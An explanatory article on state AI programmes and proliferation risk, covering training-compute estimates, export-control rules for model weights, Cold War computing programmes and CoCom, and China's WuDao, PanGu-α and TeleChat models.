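# State programmes to build AI models and platforms, and what they mean for proliferation

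## The basic ideas of state AI programmes, proliferation and export controls

In a state AI programme, a government funds and directs a sustained effort to build AI models or platforms, through its own laboratories or companies it owns or controls. A platform is the computing, software and services that developers use to train models and offer them to users. Governments have funded AI research for more than forty years. China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) now have programmes that train and release large models, and Iran and North Korea pursue smaller efforts under sanctions.

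The same AI model can draft a tax letter or sort intercepted phone calls, so other governments want to know who receives it. Proliferation is the spread of a capability that matters for security to states or groups that lacked it. Export controls, the main legal tool against proliferation, require a licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or technology abroad or to certain users. Officials wrote most of these rules for machine tools, missiles and encryption, and the rules don't suit AI models well.

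### What counts as a state programme

The simplest form of state programme is the government laboratory, where a ministry or public institute employs the researchers and pays for the machines. A state-owned enterprise is a company in which the state holds a controlling share. It may sell to the public and have private shareholders, but the government can appoint its board. A private firm under state direction is harder to identify, because nearly every large AI company takes some public money. A firm belongs to a state programme only if the government both pays for the work and can decide what the firm builds, through contracts, special voting rights or orders that managers cannot refuse.

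Whether a Chinese AI company counts as part of a state programme depends largely on who makes its decisions. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, examine company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, with case studies of Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and others. The companies that the science ministry named "AI National Champions" are mostly private. The state typically holds a minority stake and exerts influence through board seats and preferred shares, while founders often run the business. Local governments tend to offer subsidies and tax breaks rather than give orders. Cheng and Lim accept that public documents do not capture every channel of influence; a phone call from a party official, for example, would not appear in them. On the ownership evidence, though, most of China's private AI companies fall outside the definition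 of a state programme.

DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose freely downloadable models made it famous in 2025, is a doubtful case of a state AI programme. In *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, Lazarus (2026) reported in May that the company's first outside investment came from the Chinese government, and that its founder, the hedge fund billionaire Liang Wenfeng, controls nearly all of the company. The Information put the whole funding round, which closed in June 2026, at more than $7 billion. The state now pays for part of DeepSeek's work, but nothing in the ownership suggests that it directs that work, and the models that made the company famous came before the state's money. DeepSeek therefore does not count as a state AI programme for now. It would if the state gained a controlling share or the right to decide which models the company trains and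 releases.

State investment alone would be a poor way to define a state programme, because the definition would soon cover much of the industry. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* noted that the Trump administration was reportedly discussing equity stakes in OpenAI and other American laboratories at about the same time.

### Models, chips and training compute

Training sets the values of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its large network of simple calculations. These learned values are called weights and are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the files. Under hosted access, the provider keeps the weights on its own machines and users send their questions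 over a network.

Training needs specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), working in parallel by the hundreds or thousands. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the training uses. For language models there is a handy estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains where the six comes from. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about four more, making six in total. If the developer trains on the same data several times, the tokens count each time.

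The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same formula to help developers work out whether the EU's AI Act applies to them. In one worked example, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² operations.

That example is a dense model, in which every parameter helps to process every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which a small router sends each token to a few sub-networks and leaves the rest idle. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, so P in the formula should be 13 billion. With an illustrative training set of 10 trillion tokens, that gives 7.8 × 10²³ operations. Using all 47 billion would overstate the figure by a factor of 3.6. Memory needs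 still depend on all 47 billion, because the chips must hold every expert. At two bytes per parameter, Mixtral takes up 94 gigabytes, more than one 80-gigabyte H100 (a leading Nvidia chip of 2022) can store.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. Epoch AI puts this share at 30 to 50% for large training runs. Each method can be used to check the other. For a hypothetical dense model with 40 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the first formula gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and running at 40% of it, would need about 70 days. If a government announced such a model but owned only fifty of these chips, the same run would take almost four years on its own hardware, so analysts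 would want to know whose computers it had used or whose model it had started from.

A laboratory in a state programme can take a foreign open-weight model, fine-tune it on its own language and release the result under a national name. The Commission tells developers to count the compute used to produce any weights they build on. Epoch AI also includes the base model's pretraining in its totals, and records fine-tuning separately. A large total may therefore be a poor guide to what the programme could train itself. With distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger "parent", the Commission leaves out the parent's compute, so the total understates the compute the new model depended on.

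Estimates for secretive programmes should have wide margins too. Epoch AI labels its figures by confidence. The 90% range runs from a factor of three either way for well-documented models to a factor of about 31 where the training time and hardware are mostly guesswork. Despite this uncertainty, a US rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, used 10²⁶ operations as its proxy for a powerful model, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

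### Proliferation and ordinary diffusion

Most movement of AI across borders is diffusion, the normal spread of a useful technology through trade, teaching and publication. A foreign tax office installing a chatbot is diffusion, because the chatbot has no bearing on security. It would be proliferation if the same country's intelligence service fine-tuned the same weights to transcribe and sort intercepted calls in a language for which it had no analysts. The transferred model would then have given the service a capability that matters for security and that it lacked before. If the service already had an equally good system from another source, the new copy would change little, and calling it proliferation would be an exaggeration.

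An associated actor is a recipient linked to the state behind the programme, such as its armed forces, an ally, a client government or an armed group that state supports. Transfers to associated actors can be deliberate policy, but a stranger who downloads an open model may get the same capability without the developer ever knowing.

Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that the technology only partly explains why outsiders often cannot tell civilian from military use. A government can more easily press private firms to divert their products if the firms are subordinate to the state, and civilian products are more likely to be put to military use where civilian and military industry are closely interwoven. Kot traces US policy on China since the 1990s, when Washington approved dual-use exports (items with civilian and military uses) for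 civilian customers and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. As the two sectors became harder to separate, Washington moved towards restrictions on the whole country. Kot acknowledges that a single case cannot support a general theory. The argument is also in some tension with Cheng and Lim's account of founders who keep control of their companies, though the two measure different things, since a government with a minority stake may have few votes but plenty of leverage.

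### The channels of transfer

AI capability can reach another state or group by at least six routes. The recipient gets different things by different routes, so what an investigator should look for depends on the route.

| Channel | What the recipient gets | Evidence of a transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | A full copy of the weights | Papers, tenders or seized software that name the model; weights that match the original |
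| Hosted access | Answers, for as long as the provider allows | Account, payment and usage records; the provider's own reports of misuse |
| Copies installed abroad | The weights, on servers in the recipient's country | Contracts and delivery records; model files that inspectors find on site |
| Chips and computing | The means to train and run models | Customs records and serial numbers; satellite images and power use of a data centre; bills for rented computing |
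| People and joint research | Know-how | Co-authored papers, job and visa records, shared grants |
| Finished weapons or surveillance products | A working function, often without the ability to rebuild it | Wreckage, components, purchase documents, footage from the field |

Much weak reporting on this subject confuses availability with use. A download page shows that an army could have obtained a model, but proving that it did requires further evidence, such as a tender that specifies the model by name. Similarly, a memorandum signed by two governments may never lead to a delivery, and a co-authored paper shows that two teams worked together but not how much either learned.

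Channels also depend on one another. An installed copy needs chips that can hold it, so a sanctioned state may have the weights of an excellent open model but be able to serve only a few users at a time. Channels also differ in how much control the supplier keeps. A provider of hosted access can close an account at any time, but nobody can recall a model file that thousands of people have copied. Control over an installed copy falls somewhere between the two, depending on who holds the passwords and who supplies the updates.

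### How export controls treat software and technology

Export controls are national law, but many countries copy their lists from shared texts. The most important of these for AI come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that covers conventional arms and dual-use items under rules adopted in 1996. Russia is a member, but China, the UAE, Iran and North Korea are not.

The dual-use list groups items by field, such as electronics or computers. In the EU's version, according to an annex of *Technical Proposals*, each field has sections A to C for equipment and materials, section D for software and section E for technology. The list therefore mostly covers software and technology in connection with a physical item. The separate munitions list covers software in entry ML21 and technology in entry ML22.

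The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), which carries the Wassenaar wording into British law, defines technology as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of goods or software. Its examples include blueprints, formulae, tables and "models", by which the drafters presumably meant engineering models. The notes to the military list also mention "algorithms", though the notes to the UK's own dual-use list do not.

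Writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2026, Kolja Brockmann concludes that an algorithm, a training set or a finished model may count as software or as technology under export controls. The distinction matters because each category has its own test.

Export controls cover software if an entry describes it directly, or if its makers "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Some states read that phrase more strictly than others. Controls cover technology only if it is "required", which the UK list limits to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. That would include the coating recipe that lets a turbine blade survive a listed temperature, but not a metallurgy textbook, even though nobody could make the blade without knowing what the textbook contains.

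Both tests concern the item itself, whereas end-use controls concern the customer's purpose and can cover items that appear on no list. According to SIPRI, the common core of these "catch-all" rules covers unlisted software or technology intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. China and Russia are under no such embargo, so the military part of the rule, in that form, does not cover sales to their armed forces. Some governments go further. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports of US-controlled items need a licence. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS may add a company for training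 models on behalf of Chinese firms if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if the company broke no export rule.

The largest gap for AI is the exemption for information "in the public domain". The UK list defines this as software or technology made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and adds that copyright does not count as such a restriction. Model weights that anyone may download and pass on fit this definition well, but it is less clear whether weights that users must promise not to share do. Basic scientific research is also exempt, as is software on general retail sale that buyers can install without much help. The UAE is outside the Arrangement, but its control list includes the same retail exemption.

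The exemption has limits. The UK list's General Software Note exempts public-domain software only from section D of the dual-use categories, and ML21 has no equivalent note. The definition covers material that someone "has" already released, so it does not obviously exempt publishing a controlled item for the first time.

Export controls on AI are also hard to enforce. Customs officers can inspect a crate of chips at the border, but AI models, data and algorithms almost always travel as intangible transfers, by download, email, remote access or conversation. SIPRI points out that authorities then need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Some researchers do not realise that they are exporters. Under US law, an engineer who explains a controlled design to a foreign colleague in the next office may have made a "deemed export", which counts as an export to the colleague's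 country. Hosted access is even harder to classify as an export, because the model's weights never move. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took the position that providing access to a model is an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this a novel assertion.

### Classifying one imagined model

Suppose a state-owned company has trained the 40-billion-parameter model described earlier to interpret images and video, and has put the weights online for anyone to copy. It then fine-tunes a second version on an arms maker's labelled footage, so that a military drone can pick out armoured vehicles. A foreign defence ministry asks for both versions, the footage, and two weeks of help from the company's engineers. The company's home country applies the Wassenaar lists as Britain does.

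The exporter should first split the order into its parts, because each may be classified differently. The code that runs the model is software. A file of weights looks more like a table of data than a set of instructions, which suggests it is technology, though a company that ships the weights and code as one package could reasonably treat the whole as software. The engineers' help is technical assistance, which the Wassenaar definition of technology includes.

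The exporter next looks for an entry that describes any of these parts directly. If there is none, the exporter has to apply the general tests. SIPRI suggests that states add such entries, for instance for facial recognition.

The base model does not meet these tests, because its makers did not design it for any listed item and it is no more responsible for a drone's performance than for a photo-search tool's. SIPRI reaches the same view of basic machine-learning algorithms, whose uses are so broad that they rarely meet the "required" test, even where the finished model is controlled.

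The drone version, by contrast, falls under ML21.a because its makers modified it for the operation of listed military equipment. Replacing the military drone with a hobby quadcopter would not free the company from controls, because ML21.c covers software that enables unlisted equipment to perform the military functions of listed equipment. SIPRI suggests judging the footage by how much intention its makers have built into it. Raw video reflects little intention, but a set of thousands of frames in which analysts have outlined tanks by type, in the format of this drone's camera, reflects a good deal and probably counts as "required" technology under ML22. The engineers' advice probably counts too if it concerns the drone version. Arms makers often build or commission their own data sets, which SIPRI considers a point in favour of controls because it makes the purpose easier to establish.

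The exporter next checks for exemptions. The published base model is in the public domain, so it needs no licence. The company has released none of the other parts, so they stay under control. The exporter must still check the end use, because the catch-all rule would apply even to an unlisted part if the ministry wanted it for a missile that carries nuclear warheads.

The company therefore needs a licence for the drone version, the footage and the advice. Officials would have firm grounds to refuse a licence for help with a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. For conventional arms they can consult the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 and the laws of war, but SIPRI finds no agreed rule on which military uses of AI are dangerous enough to justify refusal.

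The ministry could instead download the base model, hire analysts to label its own footage, and fine-tune the model at home. No controlled item would leave the company's country. How close the result came to the drone version would depend on the footage, the chips and the people the ministry could find.

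## Government computing programmes of the 1980s in Japan, the United States and the Soviet bloc

In the 1980s, programmers built most AI systems by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as rules, which the systems then applied to new cases. These "expert systems" had no trained weights that anyone could copy. Governments that wanted to lead in AI therefore paid for faster computers and better programming languages. Japan and the United States ran the two best-known programmes. The Soviet Union and its allies had already committed to copying IBM's computers, and they agreed a joint plan for AI only in 1985.

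### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. Earlier generations of computers had differed mainly in their components, such as vacuum tubes and transistors, but the ministry wanted to define the fifth by its purpose, reasoning with knowledge. A new body, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), did the research. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

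The project depended on logic programming. In a logic program, the programmer writes facts and rules, for example that Anna is Ben's mother and that a mother's mother is a grandmother. The computer finds answers by chaining these together, and each link is one inference. Many chains can run at the same time, so ICOT expected that hundreds of processors working in parallel could solve problems too large for one.

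According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, engineers first built systems that made one inference at a time, then parallel machines, and finally the software and trial applications. Their main language, KL1, broke a program into many small tasks that each waited for their data, so programmers did not have to schedule everything themselves. The operating system, PIMOS, spread the management of these tasks across processors, because a single managing processor would have become a bottleneck. By 1992 ICOT's parallel inference machines had about 1,000 processors in total. *OS for Parallel Inference Machines* gives 256 as the largest number that worked together in one machine.

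The machines succeeded as research. ICOT built a legal reasoning system that used them, and reported that parallel programs ran several dozen to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. The *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, written for the final evaluation, said the hardware performed 100 million logical inferences per second and ranked the work "on par with the best in the world". Bibel's (1992) *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* praised ICOT for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software.

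These evaluations compared many processors with one, which shows that parallelism worked but not that an inference machine was better value than an ordinary computer. Buyers cared about value, general-purpose workstations were getting faster and cheaper every year, and the project failed commercially.

In August 1992 ICOT began giving its software away over the internet, first to users abroad and a month later in Japan. ICOT allowed anyone to use, modify, copy and distribute the programs, which came without a warranty. A two-year follow-on project continued to develop and spread the technology from April 1993.

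### DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993 in pursuit of machine intelligence. The standard history is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA funded part of their research before withdrawing its support. They never gained full access to the agency's records, so they also relied on interviews and on papers from former employees' garages and attics.

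Japan's project helped DARPA get funding for its own computing programme. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, linked the programme to Congress's worries about Japanese competition and to the Reagan defence build-up. He also insisted on three military applications that politicians could understand. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office and had conceived the programme, thought research was too unpredictable to promise specific applications. He wanted to develop chips, computer designs and AI software first, then see which applications they made possible.

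The defence contractor Martin Marietta built the US programme's showpiece, the Autonomous Land Vehicle. This eight-wheeled robot found the edges of a road in camera images, worked out the centre line and steered along it. In May 1985 it covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, slower than walking pace. By November 1987 it averaged 14 km/h and could steer around plastic rubbish bins. But shadows, dirt on the tarmac and the low autumn sun disrupted its road detection, and no single road-following method worked everywhere.

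DARPA kept adding demonstrations, so Martin Marietta's engineers chose safe, narrow solutions that would work at the next one. University researchers were supposed to test their vision software on the robot vehicle but seldom got time on it. The Army, the intended customer, had not asked for a robot vehicle. One officer complained that it was an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after a first phase that had cost over $13 million.

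The second application, the Pilot's Associate, was a set of five expert systems meant to advise a fighter pilot. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes a simulated flight in March 1988, in which Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and drew up a new mission plan. The system needed 180 minutes to handle 30 minutes of flying. Faster computers would have helped, but it also had trouble recognising some manoeuvres and predicting where they would lead. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not be used in a working cockpit.

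Battle Management, for the Navy, did much better. The developers installed their system at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Pearl Harbor, fed it the same data that the commanders received, and revised it after naval officers tried it out. By 1987, according to the Good Science Project, it had cut some tasks from fifteen hours to as little as 90 minutes. The land vehicle had no willing customer and no reliable way to see, but the Navy had helped to pay for Battle Management and had a planning problem that written rules could handle.

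Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised". Vision and general-purpose expert systems were the biggest disappointments, while speech recognition and language understanding met or exceeded the goals of 1983. They blame the poor connection between research and applications on rapid turnover among managers and on the order of contracts, which had applications starting before the research they needed. They also mention a claim that DART, a logistics program, contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the programme had spent on AI. They give no calculation for this, so it's best treated as a story that supporters told.

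By the end of 1985 DARPA was paying for 92 projects at 60 institutions. This spread made the results hard to combine, but it meant the Strategic Computing programme could survive the failure of any one idea. Japan's ICOT relied far more on a single approach. In the early 1990s DARPA's managers dropped the goal of machine intelligence and continued the programme under the name of high-performance computing. Roland and Shiman judge that the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the decade, but they give Strategic Computing only part of the credit.

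### The Soviet bloc's copies of IBM computers

In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to build a family of computers that could all run the same programs, and they took the design from IBM's System/360. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined in 1969, and Romania and Cuba in 1973. The family's Russian name was ES EVM ("Unified System of Electronic Computing Machines"), but Western analysts usually called it Ryad ("series").

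The allies divided the work by model and by component. East Germany developed the ES-1040, Poland produced the ES-1032, and Soviet plants in Yerevan and Kazan were responsible for the ES-1030 and ES-1033. Bulgaria profited especially from memory devices. Most models shared IBM's instruction set, the list of basic operations a processor can carry out, so a program written in Leipzig could in principle run in Minsk. The bloc eventually built more than 15,000 of these mainframes.

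IBM's computers were difficult to copy. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) explains that the engineers copied IBM's logical design but had to build it from their own circuits. These ran at different speeds from IBM's, so the engineers also had to rewrite the lowest layer of software, which controls the circuits directly. The ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, but Hungarian attempts to run an IBM program on the smaller ES-1020 failed. Some customers reportedly went long periods with an ES-1050, a larger Soviet model, that barely worked.

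Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them, even though the bloc had IBM's software to study. Young programmers found the work tedious, and some computer operators needed English dictionaries to understand the commands. The CIA thought that IBM's technical information, both open and proprietary, had helped the bloc more than the IBM machines it had acquired and studied.

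The CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc was about seven years behind the West in computing in the mid-1970s. It expected the machines the bloc used in the late 1980s to be comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a gap of roughly fifteen years. This was a forecast by a rival's intelligence service, but the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* also reports that the gap with IBM kept growing, and that part of the third series of ES computers was never built for lack of microelectronic components. China's current drive for self-reliance in chips is meant to avoid a similar shortage.

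The Soviet bloc had a joint answer to Japan's Fifth Generation programme. *Conception of New Generation Computer Systems* (Zakharov and Lavrenjuk, 2011) describes a plan that the socialist countries' academies of sciences approved in Prague in June 1985. The plan had ten projects, ranging from storage devices to computers for schools. Czechoslovakia led the AI project, which had a laboratory in Bratislava and aimed to develop a knowledge-processing computer by 1995.

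The AI project produced a prototype machine, SOZ-1, tools for building expert systems and some decent programs for reading text aloud. Understanding continuous speech proved too difficult. In the image-processing project, the special chips never got past the prototype stage because industry did not support them. The collapse of the communist governments practically ended the plan by 1991. Zakharov and Lavrenjuk argue that the plan's ideas were largely right, and many of them were. However, both come from the institute whose director led the plan, and the results they list include far more prototypes than products.

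### CoCom and the effect of Western export controls

Western governments tried to keep advanced computers out of the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Lewis (1990) dates it to 1949, when the United States and seven western European countries agreed to coordinate their controls; other accounts give slightly earlier dates. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the US Office of Technology Assessment described CoCom as an informal organisation. Each member applied the controls through its own laws and could ask the others to approve exceptions.

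From 1958, CoCom controlled computer exports. British manufacturers wanted to sell to the East, and Washington needed Britain to stay in the system. According to *Computers and the Cold War*, the Americans therefore let Britain export its slower computers while keeping strict control over faster ones.

Software was harder to control. Much of the IBM software information that the Soviets wanted counted as public domain, a gap that remains in today's export controls. The Soviet Union had also imported some IBM computers legally, and the CIA noted that this entitled it to take part in SHARE, the user group through which IBM's customers exchanged programs.

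*Control of Soviet access to computer technology* (1985), a memo in the files of American AI pioneer John McCarthy, argues that secrets cannot last and that "only delay is feasible". Computer products had become so complicated that copying each new version exactly saved more time than understanding its general principles. The memo therefore recommends making theft harder and legal purchase more attractive, so that the West could ask for political or arms control concessions in return.

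Evasion was common and enforcement was weak. In 1974 Information Magnetics, a Californian company, exported more than $800,000 worth of data-processing equipment to Poland and other restricted countries. Inventing Europe's *Circumventing restrictions* reports that the authorities acted only once there were 55 counts against the company. Its president paid a fine of $10,000, little more than 1% of the value of the goods, and lost his export rights for five years.

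ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* finds that only one case of evasion brought a strong American response. In that case, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the Soviet Union with restricted computer controls for machine tools in the early 1980s. The suppliers also provided continuing technical support, updating and adjusting the software at Soviet sites between 1982 and 1984.

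It is hard to say how much of the bloc's delay CoCom caused. Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on the 1960s, that changes in Western controls led to corresponding changes in Soviet technology policy. The CIA blamed much of the trouble on weak microelectronics, poor supply and maintenance, and inexperience with large software projects. Copying also caused delay, because the bloc could not start on a design until IBM had released it. In 1986, Robotron in East Germany began to copy the MicroVAX II, which the American company Digital Equipment had released in 1985, and it reached series production only in 1990. The controls probably widened the gap, but the bloc would have lagged without them.

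### What spread, and who received it

Japan's project spread knowledge mostly through published research and the people it trained. Several of the researchers worked for Japanese companies, which gained their experience even though the machines did not sell. According to ICOT (1993), more than 500 people had used its software server and transferred over 2,000 files by late January 1993. Those figures show wide interest but don't measure how many people used the programs. Some of the software was written for parallel inference machines, which few foreign laboratories had.

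Strategic Computing gave working systems to one associated actor, the US Navy. Most of its other benefits went to American universities and companies. Carnegie Mellon kept developing robot vehicles after DARPA cancelled the original project, and university researchers could have their chip designs manufactured through MOSIS, a DARPA-funded service. Roland and Shiman count this research infrastructure among the programme's clearest successes.

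The Soviet bloc spread working computers as deliberate policy. Its members could all build or buy Ryad computers, which had both civil and military uses, and the Soviet military paid high prices for Bulgarian memory devices. The Computer History Museum's *Cold War Computing* reports that Bulgaria's computer industry exported to 54 countries, with India its largest market in Asia. These were general-purpose machines and components, so a sale of Bulgarian disk drives is not evidence that the buyer gained any AI capability.

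The bloc shared AI itself mainly through joint research. The team that drafted the 1985 plan included academies from Cuba, Vietnam, Mongolia and North Korea as well as eastern Europe. North Korea also took part in the personal computer project, which developed models of a 32-bit machine compatible with Intel's 80386 processor. Zakharov and Lavrenjuk record that the models went to factories for production, but do not say whether any machines or designs reached Pyongyang.

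## China's state laboratories and state-owned telecom companies

China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national AI plan in July 2017. Its goals were for China to match the world's leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China spread the work across ministries, cities, laboratories and companies, whereas Japan had given its Fifth Generation project to one institute.

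Two public laboratories announced very large models in 2021, and the state-owned telecom companies followed. These companies already ran data centres across the country. China Telecom has published enough about its training for outsiders to check some of its claims.

### WuDao and PanGu-α

The science ministry and the Beijing city government backed the founding of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2018. It is legally a private non-profit, but it counts as part of the state programme because officials sponsored it and public money pays for much of its work.

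In June 2021 the academy announced WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters that handled text and images. According to *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023), the academy trained it on 4.9 terabytes of data, reported leading results on nine benchmarks, and signed up 22 partner companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the video company Kuaishou. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) described WuDao as about 10% larger than Google's Switch Transformer and ten times the size of OpenAI's GPT-3.

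Comparing WuDao with GPT-3 by total size makes WuDao look more impressive than it should, because GPT-3 was a dense model and WuDao was a mixture of experts. WuDao's total size is therefore a poor guide to how much computing went into it.

Two months earlier, Peng Cheng Laboratory, a public institute in Shenzhen, and Huawei had published PanGu-α, a dense model with 207 billion parameters. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) explained in *PanGu-α* that Chinese researchers needed their own large model because OpenAI gave only limited access to GPT-3 and had trained it mainly on English. They trained PanGu-α on 2,048 Huawei Ascend 910 chips, using MindSpore, Huawei's software for building and training models.

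The hard part was fitting the model onto the chips. It took up about 750 gigabytes, and training needed several times more, but chips at the time held only 30 to 40. The engineers divided the model's 64 layers into 16 groups of four and split the parameters in each group into eight slices, so one copy of the model filled 128 chips. Sixteen copies trained on different text at the same time, using all 2,048 chips.

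The team filtered nearly 80 terabytes of raw text down to 1.1 terabytes of training data. One filter removed any web document that contained more than three words from a list of 724 "sensitive words" the team had drawn up.

Partway through the run, the team moved half the chips to other experiments. PanGu-α was still improving when training stopped, and Zeng and colleagues called it "under-trained". It was an early demonstration that Huawei's chips and software could train a model of GPT-3's size, but it did not show that they could do so as well or as cheaply as Nvidia's.

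### China Telecom's TeleChat models

China Telecom is one of China's three big state-owned carriers. Its AI institute, TeleAI, started with small models. The first TeleChat models had 7 and 12 billion parameters, and TeleAI trained them on 640 Nvidia A100 chips. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) released the models in *TeleChat*, along with part of their training data.

TeleAI made its next generation of models much larger and switched to Huawei's hardware to train them. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes dense models with 35 and 115 billion parameters. TeleAI increased the training data from 3 trillion to 10 trillion tokens and used a cluster of about 8,000 Ascend chips at a China Telecom computing centre in Shanghai.

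| Model | Published | Parameters | Used for each token | Training chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat | 2024 | 7 and 12 billion | All | 640 Nvidia A100 |
| TeleChat2 | 2024 | 35 and 115 billion | All | About 8,000 Ascend |
| TeleChat3, smallest mixture of experts | 2025 | 105 billion | 4.7 billion | Ascend 910B |
| TeleChat3, largest | 2025 | 1,119 billion | 8 of 384 experts, plus a shared one | 8,192 Ascend |
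| Xing4.1-Preview | 2026 | 285 billion | About 17 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910C |

Initial training of the 115-billion-parameter model took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming six operations per parameter per training token. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would have needed nearly seven months. This was a substantial training run for 2024, but plausible given the size of the cluster.

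China Telecom's publicity was less precise than its engineering reports. Jiang, in *China Telecom say AI model with 1 trillion parameters trained with Chinese*, reported the company's claim to have trained TeleChat2-115B and an unnamed trillion-parameter model on "tens of thousands" of Chinese chips. The company said this showed that China was totally self-sufficient in training large language models. The technical report gives about 8,000 chips for TeleChat2 and its successors. The larger figure might include chips used for the second model or chips in several clusters, but there is no reason to prefer it.

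Wang and colleagues found that training ran at 36.3% of the chips' peak speed on 512 chips and 34.1% on 6,144. Epoch AI's usual range for large runs is 30 to 50%. Large clusters lose speed partly because engineers limit how many tokens the model processes before each update, as too many can harm learning. With more chips, each has less work per update and spends more time waiting for the others. TeleAI reduced the waiting by giving each group of chips several separate pieces of the model instead of one continuous block.

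Hardware failures caused most of the interruptions. The report lists 184, including 36 in the optical modules that connect the machines by light and 33 in the high-bandwidth memory beside each processor. Only eight were in the processors themselves. The longest run without an interruption lasted 288 hours (12 days). Better inspections and faster recovery kept the cluster available more than 99% of the time, but the engineers still found error codes hard to interpret and often had trouble identifying which machine had failed first.

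TeleAI's models depended partly on the work of private laboratories. Its list of mathematics data includes OpenR1-Math-220k, a public collection built around solutions that DeepSeek's R1 model generated. TeleAI may have used only the problems and final answers, so the listing doesn't prove that it distilled R1. TeleAI also became less open about its data. The European Open Source AI Index records that it published the weights of TeleChat2.5 but did not document the training data or release a base model.

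### How TeleChat3 works, and what went wrong

TeleAI switched to mixtures of experts for the larger models in TeleChat3, which it released at the end of 2025. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three models, with 105, 438 and 1,119 billion parameters. The smallest has 192 experts in a layer. A router picks four of them for each token, and one more expert processes every token. The models have relatively few but wide layers, so each chip works on larger blocks of arithmetic and spends less time idle between them.

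This design saves a lot of computing. RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* gives 4.7 billion active parameters for the smallest model and 15 trillion training tokens. This implies about 4.2 × 10²³ training operations, roughly one-sixteenth of the figure for TeleChat2-115B. Training runs described as "trained on Chinese chips" can therefore vary widely in difficulty. The trillion-parameter model was a harder test, but the training report does not give its token count or any benchmark scores.

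The most worrying problem appeared before the main training began, when the engineers ran the same model on two kinds of hardware and got clearly different training losses, the measure of how badly a model predicts its data. After they matched the settings, data and starting weights, the first loss agreed on both systems, so the forward pass was correct and the fault lay in the learning step. They compared the numbers inside the two systems and traced the fault to weight decay, a routine correction that shrinks the weights slightly to keep them from growing too large. The software on one system applied it differently. If the engineers had missed this, nothing would have crashed, but they could have spent months training a worse model.

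A power-saving feature caused the largest loss of speed. Ascend chips slow their clocks when they appear to be idle, which they detect from the length of each operation. A mixture-of-experts model runs thousands of very short operations as it sends tokens to experts and collects the results, and this triggered the slowdown during training. A new threshold in Huawei's firmware raised throughput by 25 to 30% on 4,096 chips, reducing about 38 days of training to a month.

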